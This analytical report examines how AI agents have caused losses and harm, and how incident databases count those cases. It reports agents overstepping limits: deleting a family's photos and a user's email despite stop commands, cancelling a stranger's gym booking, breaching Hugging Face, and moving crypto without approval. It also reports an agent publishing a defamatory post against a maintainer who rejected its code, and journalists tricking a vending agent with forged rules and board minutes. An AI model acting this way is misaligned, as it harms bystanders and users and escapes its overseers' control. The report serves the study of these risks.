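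The shop did better in its second phase, according to the December follow-up to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic supplied newer models, a display of what each item had cost, and a procedure for checking prices before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Another agent, acting as chief executive, cut the number of discounts by about 80% and halved the giveaways, but it also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, so counting discounts alone would overstate the improvement.

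People caught some mistakes in this phase before they became losses. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions at $260 until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic did not let Claudius make payments itself, so a person had to approve each purchase. The shop's results therefore depend on human oversight, and any comparison with a human manager should include the cost of that oversight.

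Anthropic then let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try the system for three weeks. The agent started with $1,000, and nearly 70 journalists could haggle with it. The reporter who ran the machine wrote in the Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) that it was more than $1,000 in the red after giving away most of its stock, including a PlayStation 5. The newsroom returned the console, which may be why the headline gives the loss as only "hundreds of dollars".

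Much of that loss came from deliberate manipulation. One journalist invented a company rule to make the agent stop charging, and another forged board minutes. Anthropic had invited this kind of testing and praised the results. Although real money was lost, the case is closer to a staged attack than to a mishap, and it is weak evidence of how much an ordinary customer would cost such a shop.

Andon Labs has since opened businesses with more at stake. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the agent Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease, and its mistakes included large unnecessary orders. The $100,000 is the amount at risk, not a loss. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café kitchen without a stove. At an assumed 30 cents each, the eggs would have cost $36. Mona also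 bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones.

The cost of running the agent may matter more to the café than the eggs. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, Mona's token costs, the fees for the text its AI model reads and writes, equal or exceed the takings. This is a poor business result but not a mishap in itself, because the agent is using the model as its owners intended, and a café with so few sales would struggle under a human manager too.

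Usage charges count as a mishap when an agent runs them up doing useless work. In a hypothetical case, an agent meant to make one $2 request an hour gets stuck making one every minute for a 48-hour weekend. The bill would be $5,760 instead of $96, so the loss would be $5,664. If a company publishes only its total spending on AI, outsiders cannot separate such losses from normal use.

### Larger sums

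Some much larger figures need more caution. Wang and colleagues describe a cryptocurrency trading agent that sent away 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200. An attacker had gained access to the agent's control panel and used deceptive instructions to make it move the funds. Nobody noticed the instructions in the panel until the money was gone. The amount is precise, but it belongs in a total of losses from attacks.

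*A Lesson Worth $11 Million* (2020), an essay, describes a supposed loss of $11 million at an Australian telecommunications company. In early 2018 the company put a bot in charge of every fault report. The bot first tried to fix each fault remotely. If that failed, it assumed the customer needed a visit and sent a technician. It passed a report to a human operator only when neither option seemed to apply. As a result, it kept ordering expensive visits for faults that only an experienced person could understand.

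The company had to route either all reports through the bot or none, and it had already let go the staff who used to handle them. It therefore kept the bot running during a repair project that lasted more than a year.

The author claims to have seen the failure "up close and personal" but doesn't name the company or say which country's dollars the figure is in. The sum, given as "allegedly circa $11 million", combines the cost of running the service with a faulty bot and the cost of the repair project. The author doesn't mention the wages the company saved. The company had hoped to cut its operating costs by more than 25%, and any part of that saving that materialised would reduce the net loss. The bot chose among three fixed actions according to programmed checks, so the case is weak evidence about today's agents even if the figure is right.

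A better-sourced estimate in the millions concerns the investigation of a mishap. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it had not intended this. No human attacker directed the agents, so the event counts as a mishap even though Hugging Face experienced it as a hack. At a security conference in August, OpenAI staff said the company had used 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by specialised AI chips) to investigate, and that its AI tools had gone through more than 7 billion log entries.

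For *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) asked three experts on AI infrastructure what that much computing was worth. They estimated $4 million to $15 million, depending on the type of chip, which works out to $1.33 to $5 per GPU hour. Forlini considered about $7 million a safe guess. The public would have paid far more for the same analysis through OpenAI's paid service, so an estimate at retail prices would have overstated the company's cost.

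OpenAI may not have spent any extra money, because it could have taken the computing time from its research budget. The European Commission's rules for financial firms count extra staff costs, and by the same logic an accountant might record no loss for chips that OpenAI would have paid for anyway. But OpenAI gave up whatever research it would have run on those chips, and one of its engineers said the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. The estimate also leaves out the costs to Hugging Face and four other services that the agents breached.

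## Who has been hurt, and how?

People have died in crashes of cars that were steering themselves, and others have died after long exchanges with chatbots. In the cases that researchers and database editors describe, software agents have attacked a man's reputation, deleted family photographs and removed a stranger from a queue, but not physically injured anyone. Whether an AI agent has killed anyone therefore depends on whether cars and chatbots count as agents.

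### Vehicles and machines

The collection that Wang and colleagues studied includes the 2016 death of a Tesla driver whose car drove under a tractor-trailer crossing the highway. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. The driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He had used Autopilot regularly for months and had posted videos praising it. Wang and colleagues describe his inattention as a habit that built up while the system worked as expected.

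Autopilot steered the car towards a goal that the driver had set, so it fits a broad definition of an agent. But the driver still had to supervise it, and his inattention was one of the causes. A death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is harder to exclude. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who was crossing the road and had no part in the test. The safety driver on board did not brake in time.

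In 2021 the US road-safety regulator began requiring companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. The reports help investigators find cases, but their total doesn't show how many people automation hurt, because companies must report a qualifying crash regardless of who caused it. The total includes robotaxis that were hit by a speeding motorist at a red light as well as robotaxis that ran the light. To compare automated cars with human drivers, researchers also need to know how many miles each drove and to use the same threshold for what counts as a crash.

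More recent physical injuries come from systems that guided people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers 109 entries added to the AI Incident Database between February and April 2026, seven of which concern vehicles, robots and clinical devices. In one, an onboard navigation system in Washington state reportedly sent a double-decker bus to a low bridge in January 2026, and seven people were hurt. In another, a clinical navigation system allegedly gave faulty guidance during sinus surgery in 2022 and contributed to the patient's stroke. The driver and surgeon presumably still controlled the bus and instruments, so these cases are closer to bad advice than to agent mishaps.

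The self-driving machines in the roundup did less damage. A train hit a delivery robot that was stuck on the tracks, and Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, stranding some passengers. Atherton mentions no injuries in either case. The roundup also includes a near miss in health care. A sepsis alert, reportedly generated by AI, prompted staff to give intravenous fluid to a dialysis patient for whom it may have been unsuitable, but a clinician stepped in before the patient was harmed.

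### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Wang and colleagues and Atherton each describe three deaths that followed conversations with a chatbot. Four of the six people died by suicide.

| Who died | Chatbot | What reportedly came before |
|---|---|---|
| A Belgian man | Eliza, on the Chai app | Six weeks of conversations that reinforced his anxiety about the climate |
| A boy of 14, February 2024 | A Character.AI companion | Ten months of growing attachment and isolation from family and friends |
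| A man of 76 with a cognitive impairment | A Meta chatbot persona | The chatbot insisted it was real and gave him an address; he died on the way there |
| A California teenager, May 2025 | ChatGPT | Repeated requests for guidance on drug use, then an overdose |
| A Florida man, October 2025 | Google Gemini | Conversations that reinforced his delusions |
| A Colorado man, November 2025 | ChatGPT | Long conversations that, according to a lawsuit, romanticised suicide |

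The link between the chatbot and the harm is most direct for the 76-year-old, who was travelling to an address the chatbot had supplied. In the other cases, the link depends on how the chatbot affected a person's state of mind over weeks or months, and nobody can know how that person would have fared without it. For the boy and the Colorado man, the claim that a chatbot contributed is made in lawsuits, which present one side's case but may also bring out chat logs that outsiders would not otherwise see.

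These chatbots only wrote text, so the deaths are not agent mishaps, even if the text contributed to them. Wang and colleagues include such cases because they use systems with little autonomy as a baseline for more autonomous ones. Of the 54 incidents they classed as unhealthy dependence, 49 involved low autonomy, and they point out that repeated conversation is enough to produce emotional dependence. Citing their 695 incidents as evidence that software agents have killed people would therefore be misleading.

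### Software agents

Atherton puts seven of the 109 entries under agents and operational software. They include the deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the Cost Explorer outage and a deleted folder of family photographs. None of the seven descriptions includes a physical injury. The software agents that Wang and colleagues describe did not physically injure anyone either, so neither source documents an injury caused by a software agent in health care, emergency services or industry.

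That is weak evidence that no such injury has happened, because Atherton's list covers three months of additions and both sources rely on public reports. If a hospital's scheduling agent cancelled an urgent appointment and the patient got worse, the family might hear only of an administrative error.

The share of incidents that involve harm can vary considerably with what a collection includes. In the registry that Kumar and colleagues compiled, 380 records describe an agent that acted, and 124 of those (33%) involved realized harm, which includes lost money and data as well as injuries. When they counted only generative systems, whose models produce text, code or images, 81 of 336 records (24%) involved realized harm. All but one of the other 44 records did too. Those 44 are probably mostly vehicles and robots, because the registry's other systems are autonomous machines with a physical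 body.

This doesn't mean that robots hurt someone nearly every time they fail. A crash is usually reported after it happens, while security researchers often report a software weakness before it has harmed anyone. Of the 285 records of vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations in Kumar and colleagues' full catalogue, only five involved realized harm.

AI agents have therefore killed people, if self-driving cars count as agents. Including chatbots adds more deaths, but the evidence about what caused them is weaker. Neither Atherton nor Wang and colleagues describe a death caused by a software agent that acts through a computer.

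### The maintainer whose code review became personal

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used open-source charting library for the programming language Python. Anyone can read its code and propose changes. In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement. Willison (2026) thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated, and the account turned out to belong to an agent running on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run agents on their own machines.

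Shambaugh rejected the proposal. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, partly to limit the burden on its volunteers. He had also set this task aside for beginners, although describing and measuring the problem had taken him longer than fixing it would have. The agent then looked him up and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of discrimination. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the post defamatory. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

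He spent hours that day writing a reply so that the agent's version would not be the only one. By his own account he was unusually well prepared, because he had experimented with coding agents, frozen his credit reports and removed his personal details from data brokers' lists. He also knew that the author was a machine, so he did not have to fear an obsessive stranger coming after him. He wrote that his reply had worked "for now", but that "the next thousand people won't be ready". PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quotes his view that "the appropriate emotional response is terror".

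Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. This wasn't a survey, but it suggests that the attack persuaded some readers. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. It withdrew the article and its reporter apologised. This second harm isn't an agent mishap, since people chose to publish the article, but it would not have happened without the agent's attack.

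The original attack is less clearly a mishap. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering or reading the post. The operator described supervising the agent minimally, giving it "five to ten word replies" and often telling it to respond to people without asking first. A file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down.

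Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent. By those estimates, there is a 25% chance that the case shouldn't be counted as a mishap.

Shambaugh's evidence that the attack was autonomous is fairly good. The account was active regularly, day and night, for 59 hours, and it published the attack eight hours into that period. It also wrote long, researched posts faster than a person could. But nobody outside has seen the operator's logs, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down any involvement. Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy matters little to the victims, because an agent that attacks people without instructions could just as easily be used to attack them deliberately.

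The operator protected their own private data from the agent's mistakes by running it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This did not protect strangers, because the agent could still publish on the open web. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent ran for six more days after the attack. Its account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, but he did not know the name of anyone he could hold responsible.

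### Fifteen years of photographs

In early 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete temporary office files. It deleted a folder of photographs she had taken over about 15 years, including pictures of their children and friends' weddings. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that more than 15,000 photographs were deleted. The agent had used the command line, so the files never went to the Trash, and neither Apple's backup program nor ordinary recovery tools brought them back.

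Davidov phoned Apple, which told him about an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days. He wrote his account while tens of thousands of files were still loading. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, Apple's support staff helped recover them. Wang and colleagues cite the case as an example of a user who couldn't see which files an agent was removing, but they don't mention the recovery, so a reader of their paper could easily think the photographs were lost.

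As at PocketOS, the data survived in a copy the user hadn't known about. If Davidov had noticed the deletion five weeks later, that copy would probably have been gone. His remark that he "nearly had a heart attack" is a figure of speech for fear, not evidence of a medical injury.

The published account comes entirely from the husband. The photographs and the computer were his wife's, but he appears to have made the decision to let an agent work on the computer. There is no public record of how distressed she was or whether she knew the agent was running.

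### A place on a waiting list

Bird, in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, describes building a bot to book popular gym classes. It ran on OpenClaw and Claude Opus 4.6. The mishap, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates to 30 April 2026, developed in four steps:

1. The agent found that it could book classes further ahead than the gym in Australia allowed.
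2. Bird, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, asked whether it could move him to the top.
3. The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this on the person in first place, and the cancellation went through.
4. Bird asked it to undo the cancellation. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* quotes its answer: "Bad news – I can't add them back".

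Bird had moved from fourth to third in the queue. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described this as achieving the user's request in a way he had not explicitly approved. That seems fair, since Bird had not asked the agent to remove anyone, but moving him to first as he requested would still have put the three members ahead of him at a disadvantage.

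In *AI Genie in the Wild*, Schneier (2026) took the case as proof that agents will find and exploit any weakness they meet. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) also covered it. These accounts appear to go back to Bird himself, so they count as one source. He works for a company that sells AI products, and some of Schneier's readers suspected him of exaggerating what agents can do. But it would be strange to promote AI products with a story in which his own software broke into a booking system and cancelled someone else's place.

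The displaced member has not publicly described what happened. They may have got into the class anyway, or may have found it full, and might blame a glitch in the gym's software. The financial loss was probably no more than the price of one class.

### Who pays when a bystander is hurt

Wang and colleagues observe that the person who gives an agent a job, the person it harms and the person who has to repair the damage are often different people. In their more autonomous cases, the person harmed often had no way to interact with the agent. The gym member could not stop the agent either, whereas a user can at least try. When an OpenClaw agent began deleting a Meta alignment director's email in bulk, it kept going despite the stop commands she sent from her phone, and she had to get to her computer to end the program. She lost more than 200 emails.

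One agent's mistake can affect many bystanders. Lovable, a service whose agent builds applications from users' descriptions, produced a login check with its logic reversed, so it let in the people it should have kept out. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. If each record belonged to a different person, and each person spent ten minutes (an invented figure) changing a password, they would have done about 3,100 hours of unpaid work. Those hours would not appear in the accounts of Lovable or the application's owner.

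AI agents can also harm small businesses that never chose to use them. Amazon created listings for independent retailers by copying details from their websites without their knowledge. Some of the listings showed wrong prices or stock, or replaced the retailer's photographs with AI-generated ones. These retailers may have to deal with complaints about offers they never made.

A user who loses data has a contract with the agent's provider, even if its terms exclude most claims. A bystander usually has no contract with either the provider or the user. To seek compensation, a bystander must discover that an agent was involved, find out who ran it and show that the loss was that person's fault. The gym member may not have learned that an agent was involved, and a lost place in a class would not justify paying a lawyer to find out. Shambaugh knew at once that he was dealing with an agent but could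 not identify its operator.

### The people who clean up

Published accounts contain little information about how repairing an agent's errors affects the people who do it. Shambaugh lost several hours on the day of the attack, and the founder of PocketOS lost a Saturday. Wang and colleagues recorded who was affected in each incident and how, but they report no figures for overtime, distress or lost jobs among the staff who did the repairs. They also note that neither of the two databases they used records who bore the outcome. A company could start to estimate these effects from its own payroll and on-call records, though these would miss distress and any unclaimed work by salaried staff.

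Volunteers' time is even harder to trace, because no employer pays for it. PC Gamer describes a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code reaching matplotlib's maintainers, who have to read a proposal before they can reject it. An agent can also do damage by completing a task correctly. Atherton lists a case in which an agent fixed a problem that an open-source project's maintainers had meant as a learning exercise for a new contributor, who then lost the chance to work on it.

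## What do incident databases record about losses?

Incident databases describe many ways AI agents fail, but none of the main ones gives a figure for total losses or a failure rate. They rely mostly on news stories and public disclosures, which seldom include the amount lost or how much people had used the agent. The databases also count different things. An entry may describe a deleted database, a scam that used an AI-generated video, a security weakness that nobody exploited, or a survey of many companies.

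### From news story to database entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) groups public reports of the same event under one incident number. Anyone can submit a report, and the editors also search for cases. Wang and colleagues counted 1,505 incidents in it on 17 June 2026.

The database's contents depend on where the editors look. In early 2026 Atherton searched news outlets and fact-checking services in southeastern Europe and added a run of faked medical advertisements, many of them from 2024, so the new entries don't show that such advertisements had become more common. Atherton also noticed a cluster of agent failures among the additions, but seven entries in three months can't show whether agents were failing more often or journalists were covering them more. Scams using AI-generated media were the largest group, with 22 of the 109 new entries, so the growth of the whole database is a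 poor guide to agent mishaps.

One of AIID's optional classification schemes separates harm that happened from harm that might have happened. Because the scheme is optional, some entries may not make this distinction.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository is larger, with 2,249 records on the same date. Its curators gather cases by hand from public sources and classify them by risk, harm, sector and system. Because the repository covers controversies as well as incidents, a case can qualify without a measurable loss. For example, one entry concerns ChatGPT addressing users by first names they had never given it, which may have unsettled them but presumably cost them no money.

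The OECD automates most of this work. Software groups news articles about an event, summarizes them, and labels the harm, severity, location and people affected. This lets the OECD cover far more news than a few editors could read, but the software can treat a trend as an event. For example, the OECD entry *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes agents speeding up attacks on companies in general. The software classed it as an incident on the grounds that such attacks were already happening.

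Another entry, the OECD's *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025), summarises a survey by the security company SailPoint, in which 80% of companies using agents reported unexpected behaviour. It covers an unknown number of events at many companies but counts as one entry, as does the deletion at PocketOS. The page carries a warning not to report its contents as the OECD's official views.

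### Severity without amounts

MIT's AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the cases in AIID. A language model reads the reports and classifies each incident by cause, type of risk and severity of several kinds of harm. According to MIT, the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT still expects some errors and advises users to check any pattern by other means. The ratings can't fill gaps in AIID's coverage, so the database and the tracker count as one source of cases.

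Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed a copy of the tracker's data from 10 June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents. Each incident is rated from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, including financial harm and property damage. Each kind has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the model inferred. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only ten are rated 5.

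These numbers can't be converted into money because the scale is ordinal, meaning that a 5 is worse than a 4 but the scale doesn't define how much worse. If a rating of 1 meant a loss of $100 and a rating of 5 meant a loss of $10 million, the 1,166 incidents rated 1 would total $116,600 and the ten rated 5 would total $100 million. Adding the ratings would give 1,166 for the small losses and 50 for the large ones, so the small losses would look 23 times as important even though the large ones came to more than 850 times as much money.

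A rating of 1 may also mean little or no harm. In the few rows of data that Giudici and colleagues print, an incident that endangered aircraft passengers and crew has a 1 for both malicious content and privacy, though neither seems relevant. If the model rates financial harm the same way, most of the 1,166 incidents may have caused no financial loss.

The inferred ratings need even more caution. Giudici and colleagues measured how far the ratings for each kind of harm lean towards the top of the scale. Of the ten kinds, financial harm ranked fourth for direct harm but first for inferred harm. The model apparently often infers a financial loss when the reports don't describe a direct one. That inference may be reasonable for a scam advertisement, but it isn't evidence that anyone lost money.

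Most of the tracker's cases are not agent mishaps. Its largest category is harm by malicious actors, with 567 incidents, while failures and limitations of AI systems account for 314. Even the ten incidents with the highest financial rating may include frauds in which the AI worked as a criminal intended.

### Mishaps in the Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) is much closer to the subject. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Every record has a link to a source and a word-for-word quotation from it. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a supporting source.

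The quotation shows that somebody made a claim, not that the claim is true. Still, it lets a reader check whether a record matches its source, which is harder with a machine-written summary. Kumar and colleagues also sorted the records by how each case became public:

| Type of case | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 | 84% |
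| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| **All records** | **487** | **184** | **38%** |

Most of the 487 entries in AIR are not harmful events. Five of the vulnerability disclosures and demonstrations did cause harm, and they show that realized harm need not be expensive. In one, researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to it. In another, companies had to replace passwords and keys that researchers had found exposed.

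The difference between 95% and 1% mostly reflects what people choose to make public. Journalists have little to report when a safeguard stops a mishap, so the 95% for failures without an attacker does not mean that 95% of mishaps do harm.

The 92 failures also include self-driving vehicles and cases in which a person acted on an AI system's output. To isolate mishaps by software agents, one can use a breakdown that Kumar and colleagues give for generative systems in cases where the agent itself acted. Among failures with no attacker, realized harm occurred in:

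- 4 of 4 cases with assistants
- 1 of 1 with agents that needed approval for important actions
- 16 of 17 with semi-autonomous agents
- 13 of 16 with fully autonomous agents

AIR's search covered 17 kinds of source and more than four years of events. It found 38 incidents involving generative agents but no attacker, and 34 of them (89%) caused harm. It also found 44 incidents involving other systems that acted, probably mostly vehicles and robots. None of these involved an attacker either, and 43 caused harm. More of AIR's harmful mishaps therefore seem to come from physical machines than from software agents.

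AIR's figures don't establish that greater autonomy leads to more harm. Among generative systems that acted, harm occurred in 8% of the records for assistants, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But 76 of the 83 records for assistants are vulnerability disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. Among failures without an attacker, harm occurred in 94% of the records for semi-autonomous agents and 81% for fully autonomous ones, so the increase disappears, though these groups are too small to show that more autonomy is safer. Kumar and colleagues likewise decline to infer any effect of autonomy from their data.

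A single prolific publisher can change the results. One security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records of generative systems that acted, and none of the 75 involved realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records with realized harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

Kumar and colleagues included fields in AIR for the size of the financial loss and whether the damage was reversible, but left both out of their analysis because too few sources gave this information. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources also contained no information on whether a safeguard had worked.

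The compilers work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. The company gains if agents look dangerous, and its staff decided which cases to include and how to label them. One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second could see those labels when checking them, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would have agreed. The compilers planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not running when they finalized the data. In their favour, they published the quotations and warned readers against using the counts as risk estimates, which makes it less likely that they meant to exaggerate the threat.

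### Reversibility and who bore the harm

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, did not collect new cases but drew on both AIID and AIAAIC. The two databases had 3,754 records between them. The researchers looked for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. This gave them 979 records, or 950 after they removed duplicates. They then read the linked reports and excluded 255 cases:

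- 135 in which the system was not an agent by their definition
- 52 in which no actual failure or harm had occurred
- 68 in which the problem did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it

They classed 453 of the remaining 695 incidents as low autonomy, meaning a person took part in each of the system's contributions, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning a person let the system proceed alone. Two researchers separately coded the same 139 incidents and agreed closely on autonomy, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

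The 242 cases are still not a count of agent mishaps. They include the fatal Tesla crash and the theft of cryptocurrency through a trading agent, which was a deliberate attack. They exclude near misses, because the researchers required an actual failure or harm.

The search missed some cases that were already in the databases. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records they had not retrieved and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, they would have missed about 228 relevant cases, and their 695 would be roughly three-quarters of the total. None of the 23 involved a new type of failure. The collection is therefore more reliable as a guide to how agents fail than as a count of failures.

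It is also the only one of these collections that shows much about what people could do after something went wrong. In 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents, somebody could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it. In 20, the people affected had no effective way to put things right. The second figure is not a count of permanent losses, because the researchers could code only what published reports supported, and a report may appear before anyone knows whether the data can be recovered.

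Wang and colleagues name five facts that neither AIID nor AIAAIC records:

- the agent's level of autonomy
- the number of actions between the last human input and the harm
- whether there was a checkpoint at which a person could have refused
- whether anyone could undo the outcome
- who bore it

The list slightly overstates the gaps. Kumar and colleagues point out that one of AIID's optional schemes includes a judgement about autonomy, and AIID entries name the parties allegedly harmed. But these names, such as the AWS customers listed for the Cost Explorer outage, don't show who paid.

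The missing information about reversibility matters most for estimating net loss. If a catalogue records the Replit and Antigravity cases only as deletions, a researcher can't tell which one caused a lasting loss.

### Other counts of agent failures

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) classifies 62 incidents by the kind of control that should have stopped them: controls on the single agent, on interactions among agents, on human supervision or on the company's operations. Of these incidents, 35 came from AIID and most of the others came from companies' own accounts and researchers' disclosures. More than one kind of control had failed in 51 of the 62 incidents.

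That result is useful to engineers, but the classification doesn't record the size of the loss. The collection also mixes attacks with mishaps. Its most common failures include cases in which hidden instructions made an agent leak data or transfer funds.

The collection's size depended heavily on who or what classified the candidates. Telukunta and colleagues had an AI model screen 363 candidates twice, with differently worded instructions, and resolved the discrepancies themselves, which left 50 incidents. They then gave the original instructions to another company's model. Its classifications differed in 32 cases, mostly over whether a system had acted autonomously enough to count as an agent. After the first author reviewed those cases, the collection grew to 62 incidents, a 24% increase from the same set of candidates.

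A larger count comes from Cyera, which sells data security products. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, started with 7,246 public records from AIID, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions. They used a series of prompts to have Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 clean the records and pick out relevant cases, then reviewed the results by hand. They report 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an autonomous system directly harmed an organisation with no outside attacker.

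The arithmetic behind the 188 is unclear. Elsewhere, the article describes the 188 as cases that directly involved companies' live systems, which is a different condition. The three published categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but the article doesn't mention any overlap. It also gives no error rate for the model's sorting and doesn't report how often the human reviewers overruled the model.

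Halamish and Tokarev described at least one case wrongly. In late May 2026, they wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost some recent data, but its founder had announced the data's recovery a month earlier. If they also failed to update other first reports, their account exaggerates lasting losses. Cyera also has a commercial reason to present damage by agents as a new category of risk. The breakdown by type is still plausible. Deletions and destroyed code are the largest group, with 65 cases, followed by disruptions of services or physical operations, with 30.

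The financial harm group has only 19 cases, but this is the one collection that gives several sums. Three of the cases each involve a $47,000 bill for agents stuck in loops, one of which made 2.3 million requests to a paid service over a weekend. Halamish and Tokarev call them separate incidents, but the identical bills look like one story retold with different details. If so, the total for the three is $47,000 rather than $141,000. Another agent spent $4,200 in three hours by retrying a failed task.

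Some of the other sums don't measure a loss. OpenClaw users who paid $200 a month reportedly ran up $1,000 to $5,000 a day in computing costs. If their subscriptions charged a flat fee, the provider may have paid the difference, but heavy use isn't a mishap if the work was useful. A trading agent lost 62% of its capital in 17 days, but the loss in dollars can't be calculated without the starting amount. A losing trade also isn't necessarily a malfunction.

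Claude Code moved about 1,446 USDT, a cryptocurrency worth roughly a dollar a unit, between two of a user's own wallets without the user's approval. Halamish and Tokarev classify the case under weak access controls. The transfer exposed the user to more risk but did not by itself take the money from them.

The four collections therefore give very different counts of agent failures:

| Compiled by | Failures counted | Attacks | Vehicles and robots |
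|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 38, of which 34 did harm | Excluded | Excluded |
| Telukunta and colleagues | 62 | Included | Excluded |
| Halamish and Tokarev | 188 | Excluded | Some included |
| Wang and colleagues | 242 | Included | Some included |

The collections also show different trends. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and then a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Telukunta and colleagues found 37 incidents in 2025 but only 11 in the first seven months of 2026, an annual rate of about 19. At least one of these trends probably doesn't reflect the actual number of agent failures. The definitions differ, and recent events may take months to reach a database. New complaints probably appear sooner in online discussions, which Cyera searched. Neither series shows whether agents became more or less reliable,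 because neither adjusts for the growth in their use.

### Estimating the cases that both databases missed

Statisticians can use two incident databases to estimate the total number of incidents, with a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. For incidents, the two databases take the place of the two catches.

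Wang and colleagues found 20 incidents in AIAAIC and 16 in AIID with "agent" in the title. Six were in both, so there were 20 + 16 − 6 = 30 distinct incidents. AIAAIC had six of AIID's 16, or 37.5%. If it had also caught 37.5% of all such incidents, its 20 would imply a total of about 53:

estimated total = (20 × 16) / 6 ≈ 53

On this estimate, about 23 incidents appear in neither database. The result is fragile because it depends on only six matches. With five matches the estimated total would be 64 incidents, and with seven it would be 46.

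The method assumes that incidents in one database are no more likely than other incidents to appear in the second. That is unrealistic here because both databases draw on the news. An incident reported in dozens of newspapers will probably be in both, while a complaint on a small forum may be in neither. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the estimate is too low.

This estimate could be far too low. Suppose there were 200 agent incidents, of which 50 were widely reported and 150 were mentioned only in obscure places. AIAAIC contains 40% of the widely reported ones, which is 20, and AIID contains 32%, which is 16. Neither contains any of the other 150. If inclusion in one database is independent of inclusion in the other among the 50, the expected overlap is 40% × 32% × 50 = 6.4, very close to the real figure. The formula then gives (20 × 16) / 6.4 = 50, which is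 the number of widely reported incidents, and it would give 50 however many obscure ones there were.

Title wording can distort the estimate in the other direction, making it too high. AIAAIC's title for the Replit deletion uses "coding assistant", so a search for "agent" would not find it. If AIID used "agent" in its title for an event and AIAAIC did not, the event would wrongly count as one that AIAAIC had missed.

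The wider search by Wang and colleagues shows how much the estimate depends on which records are selected. Only 29 of the 979 records they retrieved were duplicates, an overlap of 3% instead of 20%. The same formula would give a total of 7,100 to 7,500 candidates, depending on which database's copies the researchers removed. That is more than seven times the number of distinct candidates they found, whereas the estimate from titles is less than twice the number of distinct cases. The larger figure is no more reliable, because many of the candidates did not involve agents and the researchers may have missed some duplicates with different titles.

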